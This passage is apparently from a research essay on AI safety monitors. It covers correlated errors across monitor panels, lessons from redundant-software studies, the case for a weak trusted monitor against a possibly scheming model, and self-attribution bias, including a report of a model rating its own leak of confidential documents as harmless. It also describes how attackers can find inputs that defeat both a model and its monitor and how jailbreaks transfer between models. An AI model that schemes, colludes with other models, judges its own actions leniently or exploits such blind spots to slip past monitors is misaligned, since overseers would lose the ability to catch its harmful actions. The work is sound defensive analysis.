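According to the theory, the effect of averaging also depends on whether the models come from one family or several. Models that differ only in their training data have the same central prediction, so averaging them reduces variance but not bias. If guards of a certain design tend to score harmful requests in Hausa too low, the average score from a hundred retrained copies will still be too low. Models from families with different built-in tendencies can have different central predictions, and their ensemble then has less bias than its average member.

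This applies to a panel of monitors whose scores are averaged, and is a reason to mix designs while keeping every monitor reasonably accurate. It doesn't apply directly to a monitor watching a model, because nobody averages the monitor's score with the model's behaviour.

### When verdicts are simply right or wrong

Many monitors output "block" or "allow", and the equation does not hold for such verdicts. Wood and colleagues instead define the effect of diversity as the members' average error rate minus the ensemble's error rate. This number can be negative, meaning that the ensemble errs more often than its members do on average. They also prove that the effect depends on the correct answers, whatever rule combines the verdicts, so no formula based on disagreement alone can calculate it.

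Suppose three monitors check ten harmful requests. All three flag seven of them. They split two to one on each of the other three, with a different monitor in the minority each time.

| Who is right in the three splits | Missed by each monitor | Missed by majority vote | Missed if one alarm is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two who agree | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The one who dissents | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

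The monitors disagree equally often in both rows, yet voting removes every miss in one row and adds misses in the other. A developer therefore can't judge a voting panel by how often its members disagree, and needs to test it on cases with known answers.

The one-alarm rule succeeds in both rows because it needs only one correct monitor. Its drawback is false alarms, since any one monitor can block a harmless request. If five monitors each wrongly flag 2% of harmless requests, together they block 9.6% when their errors are independent and 2% when they all flag the same requests.

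Under this rule, independent errors reduce misses but increase false alarms, so a designer wants monitors that miss different harmful requests but wrongly flag the same harmless ones. A single correlation computed over all errors mixes the two kinds of error and could make a good combination of monitors look bad.

### What several correlated monitors are worth

A standard formula converts a number of correlated monitors into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose n monitors give scores whose errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their mean:

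σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The mean of k independent monitors would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five monitors with an error correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent monitors. Adding more barely helps, because at that correlation any number of monitors is equivalent to at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent ones. *Harnessing Disagreement* reports a similar correlation, 0.61, between its two AI agents.

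| Error correlation | 2 monitors | 5 monitors | 20 monitors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Five monitors with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors provide more information than any number of monitors with a correlation of 0.6. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) concluded more generally that a set of dependent information sources of any kind is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

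The formula describes the precision of an average, and it is too optimistic when one alarm is enough to flag a request. If two monitors each miss 1% of harmful requests and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the formula counts them as 1.25 independent monitors, which implies a joint miss rate of 0.01^1.25, or 0.32%. The covariance formula for joint failures gives 0.60%, almost twice as much. The second monitor catches only 40% of the harmful requests the first one misses, whereas an independent one would catch 99%.

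### Why independently built systems fail together

Software engineers ran into correlated errors in the 1980s while designing programs for uses such as flight control. One proposal was N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without communicating and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, its leading advocate, conjectured that two versions written independently would be unlikely to contain similar errors.

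Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that independent work isn't enough. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine the population of all programs that programmers might write for a task. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on input x. In later work θ is called the difficulty of the input. Now draw two programs at random, without letting one choice influence the other. On a given input x, they both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that arise in use, the joint failure rate is

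E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If the programs failed independently, the rate would be (E[θ])². The variance of θ is never negative, so the true rate is at least that high. The two rates are equal only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

Suppose θ, the probability that a program fails on a given input, is 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.41 on the remaining 10%. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 5%. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.25% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69%, almost seven times as many. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.3, even though the programmers never communicated.

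This happens because one program's failure is evidence that the input is difficult. When the first program fails, there is an 82% chance that the input came from the difficult tenth, where the second program fails 41% of the time. The second program therefore fails on 34% of the inputs that the first fails on, compared with 5% of all inputs.

Correlated failures matter even when programs are highly reliable. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of 0.02%, in which no input caused more than 10% of the programs to fail. If the programs had failed independently, a majority vote among five would have brought the failure rate below one in a billion. Reaching that rate took seventeen programs because some inputs were more likely to cause failures than others.

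The population of programs corresponds to the population of monitors that a developer might train by a given recipe. Two monitors trained by that recipe on different samples are independent draws from this population, but they will still tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. This is true even if a second company trains one of them by the same recipe.

Adding monitors to a panel that decides by majority vote can make it worse at catching difficult inputs. If 60% of possible monitors miss a certain type of request, a single monitor picked at random misses it 60% of the time, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68%. Eckhardt and Lee found populations in which adding voters helped up to a point and then made the system worse. A system that blocks a request if any monitor raises an alarm doesn't have this problem. With the same monitors, it misses the request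 22% of the time with three monitors and 8% with five.

### Varying the method

The model and its monitor don't come from one population, however. They have different jobs, and developers usually build them in different ways. The appropriate theory is the generalisation by Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, in which each method of development has its own difficulty function. If a system built by method A fails on input x with probability θ_A(x), and one built by method B with probability θ_B(x), the joint failure rate is

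E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two systems may fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This happens when inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose systems built by methods A and B each fail on 41% of hard inputs and 1% of the rest, as in the earlier example, but a different tenth of the inputs is hard for each method. On inputs that are hard for one method, a system built by A and a system built by B both fail 0.41 × 0.01 = 0.41% of the time. On the other 80% of inputs, both fail 0.01% of the time. The average joint failure rate is 0.09%, compared with 0.25% under independence and 1.69% for two systems built by the same method. All of these systems are equally accurate on their own.

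The benefit depends on how much the difficult inputs overlap.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.69% |
| 50% | 0.89% |
| 10% | 0.25% |
| 0% | 0.09% |

Because a tenth of all inputs are hard for each method, chance alone would produce an overlap of 10%, which gives exactly the joint failure rate expected from independent failures. Doing better than independence requires a smaller overlap than chance would produce, which is hard to achieve. But the table also shows that designers can gain a lot without reaching independence, since halving the overlap almost halves the joint failure rate.

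For a monitor, θ_A(x) is the probability that the model complies with harmful request x, and θ_B(x) is the probability that the monitor misses it. These could be positively correlated even if the two systems have nothing in common. An unusual encoding or a rare language, for example, may both weaken the model's refusals and make the text hard for the monitor to read. Such inputs would increase the covariance, so a monitor that merely differs from the model won't necessarily have independent errors. It must also be able to read the inputs on which the model is weak.

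Littlewood and Miller treat a method as a sequence of decisions, and show that different decisions are likely to lead to different behaviour. In software, these decisions include the programming language and how the program is tested. For AI monitors, the obvious ones are what the monitor examines and what it learns from. A probe on activations, a classifier that reads the text and a rule that checks a payment against a record are three different methods. Classifiers from three companies may be effectively the same method if they were all trained on similar examples of harmful text. The theory is therefore a reason to vary the method as well as the maker, though how much each helps with language models has to be measured.

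Littlewood and Miller prove that when several monitors have to share a few methods, spreading the methods evenly is best, other things being equal. With three methods and five monitors, for example, AABBC is better than AAABC. Their proof covers systems in which one monitor's success is enough. They found no simple rule for two-out-of-three voting, and Littlewood and colleagues explain that one can construct cases in which three different methods do worse than one method used three times, or even than three identical copies of one program.

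Accuracy still matters. Suppose a designer pairs a monitor of type A, with the difficulties above, with one that misses 30% of the requests A finds hard and 60% of all others. The second monitor does best on the requests A finds hardest, so the covariance is negative. But together they miss 1.77% of requests, slightly more than two monitors of type A would. However, Littlewood and colleagues point out that two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses may beat a pair built from the two best methods.

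A designer who knows the model's weaknesses can build the monitor to cover them, which is better than choosing a method and hoping that it does. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three strategies in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004). "Separation" means isolating the systems from common causes of failure, for example by keeping the teams that build them apart. "Forced diversity" means making the teams use different methods. "Tailored diversity" means making each layer of defence especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the other layers. In AI, tailoring would mean collecting harmful requests that the model has complied with and training the monitor on them, so that it is least likely to fail on the kinds of requests the model handles worst.

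Separating the monitoring team from the model's developers can deprive the team of information it needs. Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which Boeing regarded as an important defence against errors in the requirements. Similarly, a monitoring team that knows nothing about the model may avoid copying its mistakes, but won't know which languages and encodings the model can read.

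There is little evidence that errors can be negatively correlated, which would be better than independence. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call this example rather contrived. Littlewood and Strigini report on another experiment, in which combinations of different procedures for finding software faults did better than they would have if their errors were independent. That case is closer to monitoring, because fault-finding procedures are also used to check someone else's work.

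### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence in software is an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in the mid-1980s and defended a few years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile, all from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs chosen to resemble realistic use.

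The programs were reliable, failing on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and six never failed. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. Majority votes among three versions failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, about one eighteenth of the rate for single versions. If the three versions had each failed independently at the average rate, the votes would have failed on about 0.00015% of inputs, a rate more than 25 times lower. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

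Many of the faults behind the shared failures looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs, but they were connected by the computation that a particular input required. Copying doesn't explain the failures, since every correlated failure involved versions from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. A participant with more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming wrote a program that failed on some of the same inputs as one by a student with no such experience. This fits well with the theory of Eckhardt and Lee, in which difficulty belongs to the input and changing the programmer doesn't remove it.

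Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment. Their main objections, and Knight and Leveson's replies, were as follows.

- **The development process was casual.** The critics argued that a rigorous version of N-version programming would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published method and that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates.
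- **The task was too small to allow diversity.** Their specification had 6 pages, while a later UCLA experiment used 64. Knight and Leveson answered that they had deliberately left out any advice on how to solve the problem. The longer specification prescribed algorithms and even intermediate results, so it left the programmers less freedom.
- **Other experiments had found different results.** The UCLA researchers had found few identical faults in their programs. But identical faults aren't necessary for programs to fail together, and Knight and Leveson could find no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs did test for it and also rejected it. Kelly, one of the critics, was part of that team.
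- **The definition of failure was too strict.** Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failing versions produce similar wrong outputs. If they produce different ones, the system can notice the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which can't produce an answer when it needs one has also failed.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence, which was all they claimed to have tested. They acknowledged that the result might not extend to other programs. The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code are a poor model of industrial practice, but nobody had data showing that professionals' programs would fail more independently.

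Joseph's objection has some force for software with many possible outputs, but almost none for monitors. A monitor that outputs only "block" or "allow" can be wrong about a harmful request only by allowing it. Two monitors that both miss the request therefore give the same answer, which looks like confirmation that the request is safe.

An experiment by Anderson and colleagues, which Littlewood and colleagues describe, was closer to a model with a monitor. One program ran by itself, a test checked its results, and a second program took over if the test found a failure. Professional programmers built the system to commercial standards. The system masked about 70% of the main program's failures. The remaining 30% is roughly comparable to a conditional miss rate, although it also includes cases in which the test caught the failure but the second program then failed.

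According to Littlewood and colleagues, every controlled experiment they knew of found that systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single ones. Their main practical conclusion is that designers have to measure the dependence between failures rather than assume the failures are independent. For a monitor, this means measuring the conditional miss rate, which is how often the monitor misses a failure when the model fails.

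### When someone chooses the input

All of these results average over inputs. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, which is reasonable for the sensor readings of a power plant but not for an attacker's requests.

In the example with a shared hard tenth, an attacker who sends only requests from that tenth raises the expected joint failure rate from 1.69% to 0.41², or 16.8%. If the two methods have different hard tenths, the attacker can raise the rate to at most 0.41%. Varying the method therefore helps even more against this simple attacker than it does on average.

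But θ describes a population of systems, and an attacker faces one particular model and one particular monitor. Ordinary software that fails on an input will fail on it every time. Language models' answers often vary randomly, but an input that defeats both the model and its monitor once is likely to do so again. An attacker who finds such an input can reuse it, and the joint failure rate on that attacker's requests then approaches 100%, however low it was on ordinary traffic.

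Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies to deliberate attacks, because defenders don't know when an attack will first succeed. Diversity can delay that first success. They accept that intruders may then exploit the newly discovered hole intensively until someone closes it. On this account, independent errors give the defender time, which is useful only if somebody notices the first success and repairs the system.

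Attackers can also go beyond ordinary requests by constructing inputs that no user would write and adjusting them until both systems fail. This is easier when an input built to fool one system also fools the other. The theory of independent errors doesn't account for that effect.

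## The case for a weaker monitor that can be trusted

A monitor can also miss harm on purpose. If a capable model might work against its overseers, an equally capable monitor might too, especially if one company trained both in similar ways. One solution is to use a weaker monitor that developers trust because it is too weak to scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative). The monitor scores the stronger model's actions, and people review the most suspicious ones.

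Developers can trust the weaker model because it lacks the abilities it would need to scheme without getting caught. It would have to work out its own situation, choose which harmful actions to let through, and behave well whenever someone tests it. Developers can test a model for these abilities more easily than they can test its intentions.

### Simple checkers in engineering

Engineers paired complex systems with simple checkers long before scheming was a concern. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) questions the common belief that diversity makes software robust, and proposes using simplicity to control complex software. Crenshaw (2008) describes the resulting design, the Simplex architecture, which switches between a complex, high-performance controller and a simple, high-assurance one. The system gains the features of the first and keeps the safety of the second.

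Suppose a program sorts lists with a very fast routine that nobody has managed to verify. A short checker tests whether each item in the output is at least as large as the one before it, and whether the output contains the same items as the input. If either test fails, or the routine takes too long, the program switches to a slow routine that engineers have proved correct. The final list is therefore always in order, and a fault in the fast routine can only waste time.

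The guarantee comes entirely from the checker and the slow routine, so nobody has to know anything about the fast routine. This makes the idea attractive for AI models that nobody fully understands. But the guarantee requires a complete definition of a correct output, which we have for sorting but not for harmlessness.

### The bound for a possibly perfect checker

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out how much a simple second channel can add to a complex one. The work grew out of the protection system for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant, in which either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, and it was required only to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much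 simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates, although it may have minor flaws. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. Their argument has three steps:

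1. If B is perfect, the system can't fail. Every system failure therefore requires that A fails and that B is imperfect.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B's perfection is a fact about its whole design, not an event on one particular demand. Once p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A on one demand gives no information about whether B is perfect, so the two probabilities multiply.

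This gives

probability of system failure ≤ p_A × p_B.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

The third step doesn't work for two complex channels, because they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A perfect channel handles difficult inputs as reliably as easy ones, so the bound needs no covariance term like the one in Littlewood and Miller's formula.

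The same reasoning covers an attacker who chooses the inputs. Even if the attacker can make A fail every time, the attack succeeds only when B also fails, so its probability of success is at most p_B, which is zero for a perfect B. None of the results about independent errors offers comparable protection.

In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and what they learn about one channel may change their opinion of the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, for example, the developers of B may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the probability C of a fault common to both channels:

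probability of system failure ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C, the same limit that British guidance recommends for claims about common faults in civil nuclear systems. In the example, this doubles the bound to two in 100,000. Even proof that B is perfect would only lower it to one in 100,000, because C would remain.

A system and its monitor can both fail because of a fault in how their shared inputs are processed. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for filtering spikes out of sensor data. That part of the software had no backup with a different design. A forged invoice causes the same kind of problem for a payment monitor, even if its checks are flawless.

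### Whether a language model could be possibly perfect

A language model has no realistic chance of meeting the condition on channel B. A single missed case disproves perfection, and HaloGuard, Qwen3Guard and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode all miss some. Once a monitor has missed one harmful action that matters, p_B is 1 and the bound becomes p_A, the failure rate of the model on its own, even if the monitor catches nine harmful actions out of ten.

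Littlewood and Rushby conclude that if testing reveals a failure, engineers have to replace the whole channel. A developer could retrain a monitor after each miss, but would have no better reason to believe that the new version was perfect. The best evidence for perfection is a formal specification of what the channel must do and a proof that it does so, but nobody has a formal specification of harm.

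Weakness limits what a language model can do, but doesn't make its behaviour easy to verify. Even a small model has a billion or more learned weights, and Sizewell's 100,000 lines of code were already too complex for anyone to credibly claim they were perfect.

*Modelling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later relaxed the condition to "quasi-perfection", which allows a failure rate so small that it makes no practical difference. A monitor that misses several percent of cases still doesn't meet this condition.

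Some parts of an AI system could meet the original condition. A short program that blocks any payment whose account number differs from the one in the company's records might well be perfect at that task. But it would guarantee only that the two numbers match, not that the records are correct or that the company owes the money. The engineering argument therefore supports surrounding a model with simple, verifiable rules. It supports using a weak language model as a monitor only by analogy, so the case for using one has to rest on how it compares with other monitors.

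### Why the model shouldn't judge itself

Alternatively, the model could judge its own actions. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. It also leaves little or no gap between how the monitor and the model read the input, which is how the fine-tuned Llama beat Claude on disguised requests.

But a model may judge an action more leniently when it has just taken that action itself. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested this on ten models by changing where an action appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the other formats, it appeared as the model's own work, and the model rated it either in the same response that produced it or in the next turn, when the user asked.

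In one test, the researchers planted comments in software projects to get models to write insecure code, and kept only the cases where the model followed them. They then asked the model to rate the risk of its patch (a proposed change to the code) or decide whether to approve it. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as their own work.

Another experiment measured whether models could recognise patches that didn't work, using each project's own tests to determine which ones did. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, it ranked a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated them in the turn after writing them, and to 89% in the same response. Most of the decline came from higher ratings for broken patches, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

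In a simulated company where it could forward confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after making the disclosure itself. Differences this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

The bias was strongest when the model had just written the text itself. Claude Sonnet 4 still ranked GPT-5's patches correctly 99% of the time when they were shown in the same formats, as if they were its own earlier work, so the format alone doesn't explain the leniency. Stating who wrote a patch also had little effect. In a new conversation, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody.

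Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way, and that producing an answer acts as a commitment that affects later judgement, but they didn't identify the mechanism. There were also exceptions in some computer-use scenarios, where ratings shifted even though the model hadn't produced the action.

This makes the bias easy to overlook. A developer who tests a self-monitor on a fixed collection of other models' patches could measure 99% and then deploy a monitor that scores 89% on its own work. Moving the action and its context into a new conversation largely avoids the problem, even if the same model does the judging.

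*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes a control experiment that found no sign that judges favour text from their own model family. Judges had to pick the true account of a conversation from a list written by Qwen2.5-7B, in which every other account contained one or two false claims. Each judge's score was the share of false accounts it ranked below the true one, with ties counted as half.

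| What the judge read | Qwen2.5-72B (same family) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (different family) |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| An AI-written description of a model's activations | 0.605 | 0.615 |

Qwen2.5-7B also judged the accounts it had written, using the descriptions of activations, and gained no more from them than DeepSeek did.

The result doesn't contradict the findings on self-attribution, because all the judges received the accounts as new input, the condition in which Khullar and colleagues saw little bias. It is also weak evidence against favouritism in general. Qwen2.5-7B wrote both the true and the false accounts, so a bias towards Qwen's writing would have done little to favour the true ones.

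*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found a very strong self-preference that depends on which model a system has been told it is. Models were given pleasant and unpleasant words and matched each one with one of two AI names. When not told its identity, GPT-4o showed no significant preference between GPT and Gemini. It favoured GPT on 94% of the words when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, but on only 0.2% when the prompt falsely identified it as Gemini. Similar effects appeared across eight models, and when models evaluated job candidates and technology proposals.

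A stated identity therefore mattered greatly in this research but hardly at all when Khullar and colleagues used it to label a patch. The tasks may explain the difference, since associating names with pleasant words is very different from finding a security flaw in code. Leaving model names out of a monitor's prompt is still a sensible precaution, since it has no downside.

Even in a new conversation, a model judging its own work still has all the same blind spots, and if the model is scheming, the copy judging it probably is too. A different model can help with both problems. But a strong separate model avoids self-attribution bias just as well as a weak one, so the bias is not a reason to choose a weak monitor.

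### The price of weakness

A weak monitor may have to judge work it couldn't do itself. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how well small models can do this. They collected reasoning traces (the steps a model writes before its answer) from much stronger models. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert an error into some of the correct traces and carry it through to a wrong final answer. The small models had to say whether each trace was correct.

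The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the LSAT (the American law school admissions test). The table gives each monitor's balanced accuracy on correct and incorrect traces. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Monitor | MATH problems solved alone | MATH traces | GPQA traces | LSAT traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 21.4% | 0.865 | 0.569 | 0.646 |
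| OLMo-3-7B (7 billion) | 21.4% | 0.852 | 0.544 | 0.651 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (1 billion) | 20.5% | 0.400 | 0.522 | 0.559 |

Phi-3-Mini was surprisingly good at monitoring mathematics, though it solved only about a fifth of the problems alone. The share of incorrect traces it flagged was 73 percentage points higher than the share of correct ones. On GPQA the difference was only 14 points. A monitor can check a line of algebra using what is in the trace, much as the sorting checker can test a list it couldn't have sorted, but checking a claim about chemistry requires facts that the trace may not contain and a small model may not know.

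A model's ability to solve problems is also a poor predictor of its ability to check them. All three monitors solved nearly the same share of MATH problems, but Llama-3.2-1B flagged correct traces more often than incorrect ones. Developers therefore have to test a weak monitor on the checking task itself, in each subject where they plan to use it.

The way the stronger model writes matters too. Roytburg and colleagues showed small models growing portions of a correct trace and recorded how often they could then finish the problem. The resulting measure, "transfer utility", is

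transfer utility = average, over all x, of the small model's accuracy after seeing the first x% of the trace.

A trace that explains every step has high transfer utility, while one that skips steps leaves the small model unable to solve the problem until it has seen nearly the whole trace. On MATH, models whose traces had higher transfer utility were also easier for Phi-3-Mini to monitor. The rank correlation between transfer utility and the share of Phi's flags that were correct was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. On GPQA, no such relationship remained after controlling for trace length.

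More accurate reasoning models tended to produce less useful traces, but the correlation was modest, at −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve and ranked eleventh for transfer utility, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate and ranked first. Phi's F1 score fell from 0.83 for inserted errors to 0.47 for natural ones on GPT-OSS-120B's traces, but only from 0.93 to 0.80 on Kimi's. A strong model can therefore write traces that a weak monitor can follow, although these correlations don't prove that training it to do so would improve monitoring.

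A monitor may misjudge misbehaviour even when the model openly states it. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) added misleading hints to questions, such as a claim that a professor favoured a certain answer. Their main monitor, the inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, checked each model's reasoning for misbehaviour such as relying on the hint. In one example, the model wrote that it had used the hint, and the monitor called this reasonable.

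Missed cases were fairly rare in that study, but false alarms were common. An over-flagging index, which estimates how often the monitor raises an alarm when the model has resisted the hint, reached 54.7% for one model, Qwen3-14B. False alarms are a serious problem for a design that passes suspicious actions to people, because they use up the time reviewers need for real ones.

### What happens as the monitored model improves

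A fixed monitor falls further behind with each new generation of models because the tasks become harder to check and the reasoning may become harder to follow. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI found in its own evaluations that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. This comparison is between monitored models, so it doesn't show how much of the decline a stronger monitor could recover.

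Developers can upgrade the monitor, but each upgrade weakens the reason for trusting it. A model that can follow advanced research may also be able to scheme, so developers would have to repeat the tests that justified trusting the earlier monitor. At some point, no available model may be both weak enough to trust and strong enough to be useful.

OpenAI has used a capable model as a monitor instead of a deliberately weak one. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a monitoring system built on GPT-5.4. By October 2026, the company had several layers of monitoring for its internal agents: activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response (OpenAI, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

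### What weakness buys

Trust fits into a bound like the one from Littlewood and Rushby, because whether a monitor is working against its overseers is a fact about the whole monitor, as perfection is. Let u be the probability that the monitor is untrustworthy, and assume the worst, that an untrustworthy monitor never flags the model's harmful actions. Let m be the conditional miss rate of an honest monitor. Then

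conditional miss rate ≤ u + (1 − u)·m.

The value of u has to allow for the possibility that the monitored model is scheming. If it is, a monitor that the same company trained in the same way is more likely to be scheming too, much like a common fault in a nuclear protection system.

A weaker monitor has a lower u but usually a higher m. Suppose a strong monitor has a 20% chance of being untrustworthy and, if trustworthy, misses 10% of harmful actions. A weak one has a 1% chance of being untrustworthy and, if trustworthy, misses 25%, or 60% in a subject where it has little knowledge. The table shows the bound for one harmful action and for five in a row, assuming that a trustworthy monitor's misses are independent.

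| Monitor | Misses one action | Misses all five |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 28% | 20% |
| Weak | 26% | 1.1% |
| Weak, in an unfamiliar subject | 60% | 8.7% |

For a single action in a familiar subject, the strong and weak monitors are about equally good, and the strong one becomes better if the chance that it is untrustworthy falls below 17.5%. Over five actions, the weak monitor is far better, because each action gives a trustworthy monitor another chance to catch the model, while an untrustworthy one lets all five through. Trust is most valuable against a model that needs many harmful steps to achieve its aim. If one harmful action is enough, or all five exploit the same blind spot, the weak monitor loses most of this advantage.

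A monitor's errors can be correlated with the model's even when the monitor is weaker. A strong model makes most of its honest mistakes on difficult problems, and a weak monitor is likely to do badly on the same problems. Roytburg and colleagues also tested the monitors on natural errors, taken from problems that most of the reasoning models had got wrong. On MATH, OLMo's balanced accuracy fell from 0.852 on inserted errors to 0.704 on natural ones, and Phi's fell from 0.865 to 0.793. On the LSAT, both did better on natural errors, perhaps because the incorrect traces came from harder problems and the monitors could detect the difficulty. A panel of weak monitors would have the same limitation unless its members did badly on different problems.

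A weak monitor usually knows fewer languages and facts than a strong one, so it tends to understand less of what the model reads. Training can close part of this gap for a narrow task, as it did for the small guard for African languages. A developer can also ask the model to write out its steps, which helps when the monitor can check each step from the text alone. On graduate-level science, where Phi-3-Mini was close to guessing, the monitor would still need to get the missing facts from somewhere else.

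## Whether models that represent inputs alike fall to the same attacks

The three views of what a monitor should be first disagree about attacks. If a monitor reads inputs the same way as the model, attackers can't get a message past it by exploiting differences between the two readings. But if systems with similar representations fall to the same attacks, an input that defeats the model will probably defeat its monitor too.

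Attackers often build an attack against a model they can study, such as one with public weights, and then use it on a model they can't. If the attack also works on the second model, researchers call this adversarial transfer. Szegedy and colleagues (2014) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) showed that when tiny changes to a picture make one image classifier mislabel it, the same changes often fool other classifiers.

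Text jailbreaks also transfer. In 2023, Zou and colleagues built some on open models that also worked on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But in 2024, two teams tried the same with pictures and failed. A picture that overrode the safety training of one vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) had little or no effect on others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to where the attack acts. Attacks on the input can transfer, but attacks on a model's internal numbers usually can't, unless the other model uses similar numbers.

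### The same function with different internals

Their proof compares two networks that always give the same output but represent inputs differently. The first turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and computes a score from them:

f(x) = w·φ(x),

where w holds a weight for each number. The second network's representation is the first one's multiplied by the inverse of a matrix Q, and its weights compensate for the change:

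φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw.

The two changes cancel out. The second network's score is w·QQ⁻¹φ(x), which equals w·φ(x) for every input.

Suppose an attacker changes the input from x to x + d. The networks agree on every input, including this one, so the attack does exactly the same damage to both. Now suppose the attacker leaves the input alone and adds a vector δ to the representation. The first network's score changes by w·δ, and the second's by

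w̃·δ = (Qᵀw)·δ = w·(Qδ).

These are equal for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, which an arbitrary matrix won't satisfy.

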